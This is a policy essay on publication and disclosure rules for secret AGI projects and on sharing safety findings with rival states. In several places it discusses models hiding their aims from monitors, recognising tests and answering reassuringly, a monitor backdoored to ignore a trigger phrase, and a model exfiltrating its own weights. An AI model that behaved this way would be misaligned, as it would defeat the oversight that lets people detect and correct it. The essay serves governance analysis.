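Suppose a state AGI project relies on a monitor that checks its models' internal activity for hidden aims. A researcher discovers that the monitor misses most hidden aims in the newest model, and she wants to warn companies that use similar monitors. Reviewers could find a reason to cut every important statement in her draft.

| What she wants to say | What a reviewer could say against it |
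|---|---|
| The monitor missed 30 of 40 known cases | It shows how well the model conceals things, and so how capable it is |
| It fails because the new model reasons in a part of the network that the monitor doesn't read | It describes the model's design |
| The project relies on this monitor | It tells an attacker how the project guards its models |
| Nobody should rely on monitors of this kind | Coming from her, it confirms the other three |

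The first three objections have some merit. The fourth is dangerous because it would remove the only sentence that other developers really need. After all four cuts, she could still report that monitoring is difficult.

A colleague's paper saying that the monitor worked well on last year's model would raise similar objections, but managers would want it published and might declassify whatever it needed. Suppressing unfavourable studies in this way can mislead outsiders even if every published paper is accurate. For example, if five of ten studies of the monitor are favourable, and four of those get through review but only one of the others does, outsiders will see an 80% success rate when the true figure is 50%.

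She could report the problem inside the government instead. The Energy Department's rules protect a contractor's employee who tells her employer, the department or a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. That route is still open. In July 2026, the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals ruled on a Livermore employee's complaint in *In the Matter of Alejandro Ayala*. But Doyle's first complaint failed because the office thought a "debatable" claim about misapplied guidance didn't reveal a substantial violation of any rule. A claim that a safety method fails will nearly always be debatable at first.

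The project could also withdraw her access to the model without revoking her clearance. Doyle's lawyer said that employees have no way to challenge this. Losing access would be worse for an alignment researcher than for a political scientist, because without the model she could not prove that she was right.

### Safeguards for authors

Binding deadlines would help most with urgent warnings. The agencies' present deadlines are only targets, and Goodman reported waiting 11 months. The objection is that a hurried reviewer will miss a secret or refuse everything to be safe, and publication can't be undone. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the paper could therefore go automatically to an appeal body, instead of the author being free to publish. Ten working days, the Defense Department's figure for articles, seems reasonable for a short warning.

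Reviewers should also give written reasons for each cut, citing the entry in the classification guide and the harm they expect. Those reasons would reveal what the project was keeping secret, so the project couldn't publish them or give them to a former employee who had lost her clearance. It could still publish the number of cuts each year and the share that reviewers withdrew on appeal. If that share were often near Immerman's 80%, Congress would know that something was wrong with the review.

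An appeal to a body outside the project would take the decision away from people whose method had just failed. Officials would object that an outside body knows less about rivals and might leak. Doyle's case also suggests that an outside opinion may not help the author, since two departments reviewed whether his article contained classified information and agreed with the laboratory's decision. An appeal body should also ask whether reviewers had cleared the same fact for someone else, and it should be able to preserve a researcher's access to the model until it rules.

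I think the most valuable safeguard would be a presumption that negative safety results are publishable. To block one, officials would have to identify a specific harm that outweighed the harm to developers who kept trusting the failed method. There are good objections. A report that a monitor fails shows attackers what to exploit, researchers might present a capability finding as a safety failure to get it published, and a mistaken report could lead companies to abandon a method that works. The presumption should therefore cover the conclusion and its general cause, but not the failure rate or the details of the model. Companies could then test their own monitors before deciding whether to abandon them.

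## Whether outsiders can trust partial disclosures

A partial disclosure is a release in which the discloser decides what to show and what to hide. A secret project would choose most of what outsiders saw, even if it published negative results by default. It would also gain from looking safe, because Congress would be more willing to fund it and its managers more likely to keep their jobs.

### Why silence should be bad news

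Economists have studied this problem in markets, where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a seller can't gain by keeping quiet. Suppose five developers have models with safety grades from 1 to 5. Each can prove its grade at no cost or stay silent, but none can lie. Buyers know all this and judge a silent developer by the average grade they expect:

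1. If everyone is silent, buyers expect a grade of 3, so the developers with grades 4 and 5 do better by disclosing.
2. Buyers now expect a silent developer to have a grade of 2, so the one with grade 3 discloses.
3. The expected grade falls to 1.5, so the developer with grade 2 discloses.
4. Only the worst developer is still silent, and everyone knows why.

If this worked for a secret AGI project, outsiders would assume the worst about anything missing, and the project would voluntarily release its results to correct them.

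But the argument works only if buyers know there is a grade to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if investors aren't sure whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Outsiders wouldn't know which tests a secret project had run, so they wouldn't notice that a result was missing.

Outsiders can also only treat silence as a sign of bad news if disclosure wouldn't harm the discloser. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure does harm sellers, for example because competitors can use the information, some with fairly good news stay silent too. A secret project can always give this reason for its silence. Its officials might withhold both an excellent score and a terrible one because either would show how strong the model is. The US testing centre's silence about American models since June 2026 is hard to interpret for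 the same reason.

People are also more trusting than the theory assumes. In a laboratory experiment by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), players who received no report guessed too generously about what the other player was hiding.

### Four passes out of how many?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the selection matters. Suppose outsiders think a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe system passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.6, and the tests are independent.

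If the project announces four tests, a safe system has a 0.9⁴ = 0.656 chance of passing them all, and an unsafe one has a 0.6⁴ = 0.130 chance. If the system passes all four, the chance that it is safe rises to 0.656/(0.656 + 0.130), or about 84%.

Now suppose the project secretly runs ten tests and publishes four passes. A safe system is almost certain to pass at least four of the ten, but an unsafe one will also do so about 95% of the time. The chance that the system is safe is then 1/(1 + 0.945), or about 51%, so outsiders have learned almost nothing from the four passes.

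| What the project does | Chance that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| Announces four tests and reports four passes | 84% |
| Runs ten secret tests and shows four passes | 51% |
| Runs ten secret tests and shows eight passes | 85% |
| Announces ten tests and reports nine passes and a failure | 91% |
| Announces ten tests, shows four passes and has no innocent reason to hide the rest | 0.1% |

The last row illustrates Grossman and Milgrom's argument, since outsiders can infer that the other six results were failures. An honest project should find the row above it encouraging, because admitting one failure in ten is more convincing than reporting four perfect results. Officials would struggle to justify hiding the number of tests a project has run, as it reveals very little about how the models work.

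Real tests are rarely independent. A model that can recognise one test can probably recognise similar ones. If four tests all measure the same thing, passing all four is no stronger evidence than passing one, and would raise the chance that the model is safe only to 60%.

### Announcing tests and sealing results

Medical researchers had a similar problem with trials that measured many outcomes and reported the favorable ones. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same period, but registration probably explains some of the difference.

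An AGI project could likewise announce how many tests it will run, what each one measures and when it will report, without publishing the questions. But it could run tests in secret first. If it tried ten privately and then announced four that its model had passed, the chance that the model is safe would be back at about 51%. Someone outside the project should therefore choose at least some of the tests.

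The project could also commit itself to results that it can't yet publish by using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint under a good modern function. The procedure would be:

1. The project writes each of its ten results in a separate file and adds a long random number to each. Without the random numbers, outsiders could hash every plausible score until one matched.
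2. It publishes the ten fingerprints on the announced date.
3. When it later releases a result, it also releases the random number, and anyone can check the fingerprint.

Outsiders would then know that ten results existed and how many remained secret. A dishonest project could still put false results in the files or leave the worst ones sealed forever. But the method prevents people from changing their story later, which is useful if a model does something alarming and officials want to claim they knew about the danger all along.

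### Letting someone read the full text

Someone independent could also read everything and tell the public whether the released version is fair. The nearest real case involves a company, Anthropic, which in October 2025 released a redacted report on whether its models might sabotage its work or help to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and agreed that the risk was low.

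METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also assesses the redactions. METR asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had weighed its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed details of how it filtered data and trained models, how its models differed, and what its researchers were working on. METR thought these redactions were justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction, so readers could be more confident that the rest was intact.

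METR's questions proved more valuable than its verdict on the cuts. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't taught the model to hide suspicious reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. But METR had interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's answers, and it couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much computing power the company had used.

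METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time there were five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. METR found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside. But METR didn't think publishing any of the five would have greatly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

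METR's more telling criticism was of a survey result Anthropic had published, so a reader who checked only the redactions would have missed the problem. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff surveyed thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. Five had originally given more positive answers and changed them after someone followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

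METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A secret project's model would have no record of public use.

### What the August 2026 report left out

The difference between the public and private versions mattered more in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

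The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But the wording left out the uncertainty, which outsiders most needed to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

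Anthropic has since let METR see much more. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions with the evidence they can share.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows both what outside evaluators can learn and what they may be unable to publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October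 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Some of this evidence was so sensitive that METR found it hard even to describe what was missing.

A secret AGI project would have a reason to redact nearly everything. Outsiders who read its unredacted findings should at least be allowed, as METR was, to tell the public that redactions exist and whether the conclusions depend on them. METR made such a statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The statement takes one sentence and reveals almost no secret information.

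### How independent is the reader?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic had held a veto over publication of the earlier Opus 4.6 review.

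METR has nonetheless published unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026 it judged that part of another Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to change the public version (METR, 2026). The more general worry is that a developer can choose a more lenient reviewer next time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to developers. For a state AGI project, the clearinghouse would have to answer to Congress, because otherwise the executive branch would be choosing its own auditor.

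Even a fully independent reader might not be enough. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. An accountant can certify a company's books because accountants agree on how to keep them, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This objection applies more strongly to AI than to the ageing plutonium that JASON reviewed, where scientists largely agreed on what to measure.

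Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions in the November assessment but thought them acceptable if it would not have been released otherwise. He also wants Congress to subpoena the full text. That seems a reasonable compromise for a state project, provided that some members of Congress have staff who can understand it.

### What state law requires of redactions

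California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish certain safety documents and lets them redact text only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

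These rules would discourage unexplained gaps and preserve the evidence for any later investigation. But they don't require an independent party to compare the two versions. "Trade secrets" is also broad enough that it could cover most of what a developer would rather not publish.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have let state officials see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, and the two laws' redaction rules now appear to be much the same. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

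Neither law is likely to bind a federal AGI project, because states generally can't regulate the federal government. Congress could apply similar rules to such a project and add the official access that New York first proposed.

### Replication and technical proofs

Outsiders can try an alignment method on their own models, but success there doesn't show that the project's model is safe, because the two models may differ in important ways. METR thought that even two models from the same company, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, might differ enough that the older model's good behaviour gave little assurance about the newer one.

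Technical proofs are meant to establish facts about the secret model itself. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud that such proofs could prevent, in which a provider replaces an expensive model with a weaker, cheaper one. An AGI project might similarly test a safer model and present the results as its strongest model's.

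One approach is attested computation, in which a chip measures the software it is running and signs a statement with a secret key installed by its manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes how features already available in modern processors and some AI chips can show that nobody has tampered with the code. This is relatively cheap, but outsiders have to trust the hardware. A state project would have unlimited physical access to its own chips, and in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access could extract keys from such systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

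A zero-knowledge proof instead uses mathematics to let someone prove that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it, which here would be the model's weights. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built such a system for language models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes proofs that stay the same size however many layers the model has, and tests the approach on a language model called ZK-DeepSeek.

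Speed has been the main obstacle. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint in which an 8-billion-parameter model needed 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) on one processor core. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If that applies to running time, an hour of testing would take three or four days on the same machines, which is slow for a product but tolerable for an important safety test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace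 of AI development.

None of these proofs would show that the test was sound, or that the project had no stronger model elsewhere. If a model recognised a test and gave reassuring answers to hide its aims, the proof would still be valid, because it would confirm only that this model had given those answers.

### When a true warning looks like a trick

Outsiders can also be too suspicious. In April 1941 Winston Churchill warned Joseph Stalin about German troop movements. Stalin suspected that Britain wanted to drag the Soviet Union into the war, and he discounted Churchill's warning and many others before Germany invaded in June. A Chinese laboratory might dismiss an American warning about a training technique as an attempt to slow its work.

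A warning is less credible the more tempted its sender would be to invent it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a fault is real, and that the project would certainly warn it if so. If the project would also have a 50% chance of sending the warning when there was no fault, receiving it raises the rival's estimate only to 33%. If the chance of a false warning were 5%, the estimate would rise to 83%.

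Redactions increase outsiders' distrust when the discloser is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, and two months later the company withheld most of the key evidence about its own acceleration. It had a plausible reason, and METR's conclusions supported the concern about speed. But a competitor could still suspect that the company wanted everyone to stop while it was ahead.

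The best way to make a warning believable is to send a test with it. A rival that sees a one in three chance of a serious hidden fault should be willing to spend a week checking for it, even if it distrusts the sender. A test won't work for a fault that appears only in training runs larger than any the rival has tried. The project could then make its warning more believable by giving up something itself, such as the use of its best model, but the rival would need to be able to confirm this.

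## Sharing safety findings with rival states

A rival that believes a warning may still be unable to use the fix, because some fixes work only if their inventors help install them. The United States faced this problem with devices that stop nuclear weapons from exploding by accident or without permission. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) tries to explain why the United States shared such technology with some countries and refused it to others.

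### A lock and a sensor

A permissive action link is a switch that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. It guards against thieves and against soldiers who might use a weapon without orders. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the links for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries.

An environmental sensing device keeps a weapon from arming until the weapon has experienced the physical conditions of its intended use. The sensor in a missile warhead might prevent arming until it detects the strong, sustained acceleration of a launch, which a thief couldn't easily reproduce. Sensors help less when an accident resembles an attack. The bomb at Goldsboro fell from its aircraft much as it would have in a deliberate drop, so sensing the fall gave no protection.

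An engineer can explain the basic idea of the lock in a sentence, and the early versions were fairly simple. A sensor, however, has to suit a particular weapon. To help another country fit one, an American engineer would need to know how that country's missile accelerates and how its arming circuit works, and would probably reveal something about American warheads in the process. Locks also became more specific to each weapon over time, because designers put them deep inside to stop anyone from bypassing them.

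### Why the United States helped Russia but not China

Ding compares four decisions. The contact column covers weapons scientists only.

| Country and period | Kind of method | Contact between scientists | Political relations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Very little | Hostile | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Late and brief | Mixed | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Almost none | Sanctions, then an alliance | Withheld |
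| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular | Friendly at first | Shared |

Sharing the idea of locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union required hardly any cooperation. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new American locks in a public speech. Soviet engineers could then build their own version without an American seeing a Soviet weapon. Soviet weapons did later have similar controls, though it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed.

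China asked for help with warhead locks in the 1990s, after the technology had become much more complex. The Clinton administration refused because it thought explaining them would reveal too much about American weapon design. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories began regular exchanges only in the mid-1990s, and these collapsed around 1999 amid accusations that China had stolen warhead designs.

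Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might steal one. The United States gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites, but not the devices that go inside a weapon.

American and Russian scientists had already built up some trust. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured each other's underground nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, and in 1992 the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. An agreement in December 1994 let the two sides exchange technical information on keeping warheads safe and secure.

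Ding argues that complex safety devices depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and that documents don't capture. The devices also involve the whole weapon, so experts can't discuss them for long without getting close to secrets. Unlike sharing a simple lock, sharing these devices requires each side to trust that the other's experts will stay within the agreed limits, and the two sides build that trust through regular technical contact.

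Neither low effort nor good relations fully explains when governments share. Sharing with Russia involved years of meetings and joint projects, which took far more effort than a speech. Good relations explain that case better, since the two countries were on unusually good terms in 1994. But the United States told the Soviet Union about its locks during one of the worst periods of the Cold War, and it refused to share complex devices with Pakistan while the two countries were allies against the Taliban.

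Another possible explanation is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help countries like Pakistan make or acquire nuclear weapons, and officials feared a safety device might count as help. That can't explain the refusal to China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear power.

Ding's theory fits all four cases, but that is a small sample, and in the most important case the effect of trust is hard to separate from that of politics. American and Russian scientists could meet regularly only because their governments let them. The danger was also greater in Russia, which had inherited an enormous arsenal and could barely pay the people guarding it. The cases suggest that a rival can use a simple method without much trust, but that leaders' good intentions won't be enough to transfer a complicated one.

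### The recipient's fear of a hidden switch

Pakistani officials reportedly worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. The fear was reasonable, because a country can't easily prove that a device has no secret function, and the United States would have had an obvious use for one.

A finished AI monitor would raise the same suspicion. The project could train a monitor to ignore any text containing a certain phrase, and a Chinese laboratory might examine the monitor for months without noticing. So the method IBM used with DES, releasing a hardened product while hiding the attack it resists, is a poor way to help a rival. Sending a recipe that the rival can follow with its own data and staff would be better.

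Sharing a method for building monitors wouldn't fully reassure a rival state. If both countries used the same method, their monitors would probably miss the same things, and the project would know more about those gaps because it had used the method for longer. Listing the known failures would reassure the rival but also reveal weaknesses in the project's own monitor.

### Whether alignment methods are more like the lock or the sensor

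Some alignment methods are simple enough for a rival to adopt quickly. Anthropic limited the harm from cheating in training by telling the model that cheating was allowed, and a Chinese developer could try the same thing immediately. Anthropic's tool for turning a model's internal activity into text is more complicated, but a developer can use the released code to train a version for its own model without giving anyone else access to that model.

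A safety method is hard to share without also sharing capabilities if it works only as part of a particular training process. For example, the project might stop its models from hiding their aims by changing the order of the training stages and the way it rewards long tasks. To make this work for a rival, the project's engineers would have to see how the rival trains its models and explain how they train their own, which would be close to a joint capabilities project.

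AI developers can experiment far more easily than weapons engineers, who could not test a warhead sensor in an actual nuclear war. A laboratory can apply an alignment method to hundreds of small models, learn from the failures, and build up much of the tacit knowledge without the inventor's help. Most published alignment methods therefore seem more like the lock than Ding's theory might at first suggest. The exceptions are methods for faults that appear only in the largest models, where each experiment might take months.

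### Four areas of cooperation and their risks

Bucknall and colleagues ask a more practical question, which is where rivals could work together on AI safety with the least danger. They consider four risks:

- The work might advance the most capable systems in the world.
- It might help the rival more than the country that is ahead.
- It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the defences of a power grid.
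- It might give someone an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

The paper considers these risks in four areas: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a standard form for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software.

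| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing other secrets | Opening a path to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, though formal methods might reveal new properties of a system | Low if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Inspectors might see hardware and security systems | A rival might build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very low, because they write down existing knowledge | Very low, for the same reason | Low if the parties avoid sensitive topics | Little direct risk, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
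| Infrastructure | General tools can serve capabilities research too | Limited, since each side can see what the other does on a shared system | Details of national computing facilities | Misuse of shared computers, and tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, when developers chase a score | Elicitation methods can improve a model directly | Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may need secret facts | Joint testing may give a rival access to the models |

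Bucknall and colleagues found verification and protocols easier to cooperate on, for different reasons. Verification mostly confirms a claim that someone has already made, so it needn't produce new knowledge about how to build AI. Protocols draw on what both sides know, and each side can follow them on its own without access to the other's models. Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid the other two areas, and they didn't compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. An area might look safe mainly because cooperation there achieves little.

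Bucknall and colleagues' case for verification depends on conditions that a secret project doesn't meet. They suggest limiting checks to facts that both sides already know, as under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. China wouldn't know the size of a secret project's training runs, so confirming it would reveal new information. The two countries could still develop verification tools together and decide later whether to use them. They would probably want to develop them openly and reward anyone who found a flaw, since that is the best defence Bucknall and colleagues offer against a planted backdoor.

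They also suggest that countries could agree on standards for protecting model weights without revealing their own security arrangements. This closely resembles the nuclear lock. The United States would gain if criminals found it harder to steal a Chinese model, but American spies would find it harder too, so the NSA might well object.

### Testing the verdict on protocols

Incident reports are a good test of the claim that protocols reveal little, because the American and Chinese governments have chosen to work on these reports. Suppose they agree on a form that covers what happened, whether the model is contained, whether it threatens the other country and what other developers should check. Designing the form reveals nothing, but filling it in could.

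If the United States reported that a model had copied its own weights out of a sealed data centre, Chinese officials would learn that an American model was capable of this. If no company had such a capable model, they could guess that the government did. Bucknall and colleagues' verdict therefore holds for writing a protocol but not always for using it. They partly anticipate this, noting that any standard must specify what information each party should share, and with whom.

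The government could reveal less about its own project by sending alerts about it through the same office as alerts about companies, without naming the developer. One alert among many would be weak evidence of a secret project. This works less well when company incidents become public, because Chinese analysts could match alerts to news stories and look closely at any left over.

The threshold for alerting a rival state to an incident also affects how much the alerts reveal about the secret project. A low threshold would produce many alerts and hide the project's among them, but officials might stop reading them. A high threshold would make every alert alarming and reveal a great deal. A sensible compromise might be to require prompt alerts only for incidents that could affect the other country, and to share lessons from the rest in a yearly summary.

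### What experts can discuss unofficially

Much of the contact between rivals takes place in track II dialogues, meetings of academics and other experts who don't represent their governments. *Topics for Track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) asks what people can discuss there without leaking sensitive information and suggests, among other things, sharing best practices and lessons from regulating AI in particular countries. This is safe because the laws are public and the lessons don't depend on how anyone trains a model.

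RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for official talks. It cites the history of permissive action links to argue that it may again be in the United States' interest to make a competitor safer. But it warns that technical help could advance China's capabilities, and suggests that talks about risk management and incident reporting are safer. It adds that experts may need to meet now if their governments are to cooperate later.

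Those two pieces of advice conflict somewhat. If Ding is right, trust comes from experts working on technical problems together, which they can't do much of while avoiding technical matters. The best solution is probably to work on technical problems that are no longer sensitive. American and Chinese researchers could jointly repeat published alignment experiments on models that anyone can download, much as American and Russian scientists reviewed old criticality accidents. Each side would learn how the other works and whether it keeps to the rules, without having to reveal anything new.

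Academics already have some of this contact. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. A secret project's own scientists would have the most useful knowledge, but they would be the hardest to include and so would have the least chance to build trust. They would need permission to attend, and a Chinese colleague could learn something from the subjects they refused to discuss.

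Nuclear contacts between the United States and China have meanwhile weakened. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how American and Chinese experts worked together between 2014 and 2020 to reduce nuclear dangers, including nuclear terrorism. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, writes that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, though NTI helped hold an unofficial meeting near Beijing in July 2026. Relationships like these take years to build, so a government can't create them quickly when it urgently needs them.

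### Where US–China contact stands in late 2026

The first official US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted. But that November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

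Talks restarted after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings, 2026). The same shared interest made nuclear locks worth discussing. By July, China wanted technical talks instead of political ones, according to a single source cited by Quartz (2026), which would reverse its position in Geneva.

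On 20 September Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week the two governments had agreed to the system in principle. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The leaders also agreed to improve crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

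In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might stifle the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. As of early December, no public report seems to confirm that the dialogue planned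 for November took place.

This record gives some support to the ranking by Bucknall and colleagues, because the governments agreed on an incident channel, which is a protocol, before they agreed on any joint testing. It also fits Ding's distinction, since an alert is simple and needs little trust. But an agreement to set up a channel is easy to sign, and nobody has shown that either side will use the channel.

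The choice of negotiators is a reason for doubt. China's commerce ministry said that the September talks took place under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai think this helps because the trade teams meet often and know each other, but they also expect it to pull the talks towards trade. Trade officials may be able to keep the two sides talking during a dispute, but they can't judge whether a method for detecting an AI's hidden aims works, and their meetings won't build trust between the people who can.

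Each side also suspects the other's motives. Former American officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may have helped persuade sceptics in Washington, but a Chinese official who read it would have good reason to say as little as possible. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina asks that both sides exchange incident reports and evaluation methods. She says China would not accept a passive role in a framework that the United States had defined alone.

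Her condition would be awkward for a secret American project, which would have to report its own incidents to learn about Chinese ones. It would also have to disclose some evaluation methods, which Bucknall and colleagues consider among the riskier things to share.

### Export controls favour publication

American export rules treat published findings differently from private ones. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, generally don't cover unclassified technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, including through a paper posted on the web. If the project published an alignment method, a Chinese company could use it without anyone needing a licence.

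Privately warning a Chinese AI company about a safety problem could be illegal under US export law. Sending unpublished technology to China is an export, and so is explaining it to a Chinese citizen in California. Whether an export requires a licence depends on the technology and the recipient. Most alignment methods probably aren't on the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, but exports to companies on its Entity List face much stricter rules. The department added Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, to the Entity List in January 2025, so an American engineer who privately warned Z.ai about a dangerous training technique might need a licence to include the technical details.

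The rules thus make it easier to publish a finding than to share it with one rival. That suits a method that would do little to advance capabilities, but it is unhelpful when a finding would be fairly safe for a Chinese laboratory to have but dangerous for criminals to have. Officials can grant a licence in such a case, though probably not quickly enough for an urgent warning. If the finding is secret, an authorised official would first have to declassify it or approve its disclosure to a foreign government.

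China's commerce ministry likewise exempted basic scientific research and knowledge already in the public domain when it restricted exports of rare-earth technology in October 2025. China's controls on AI technology were still changing in late 2026, so a Chinese laboratory might hesitate to send a foreign colleague anything it hadn't already published.

China's rules on software flaws may be a bigger obstacle. Since September 2021 they have forbidden people to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether this covers a fault in the way a company trains its models, but a cautious lawyer might assume that it does. Under that reading, a Chinese company that discovered such a fault would have to stay silent or go through its government. The incident channel could solve this problem for both countries if each named an office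 that could lawfully receive companies' reports and pass on warnings without waiting for a licence.

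## Publication rules in proposals for national, allied and international AGI projects

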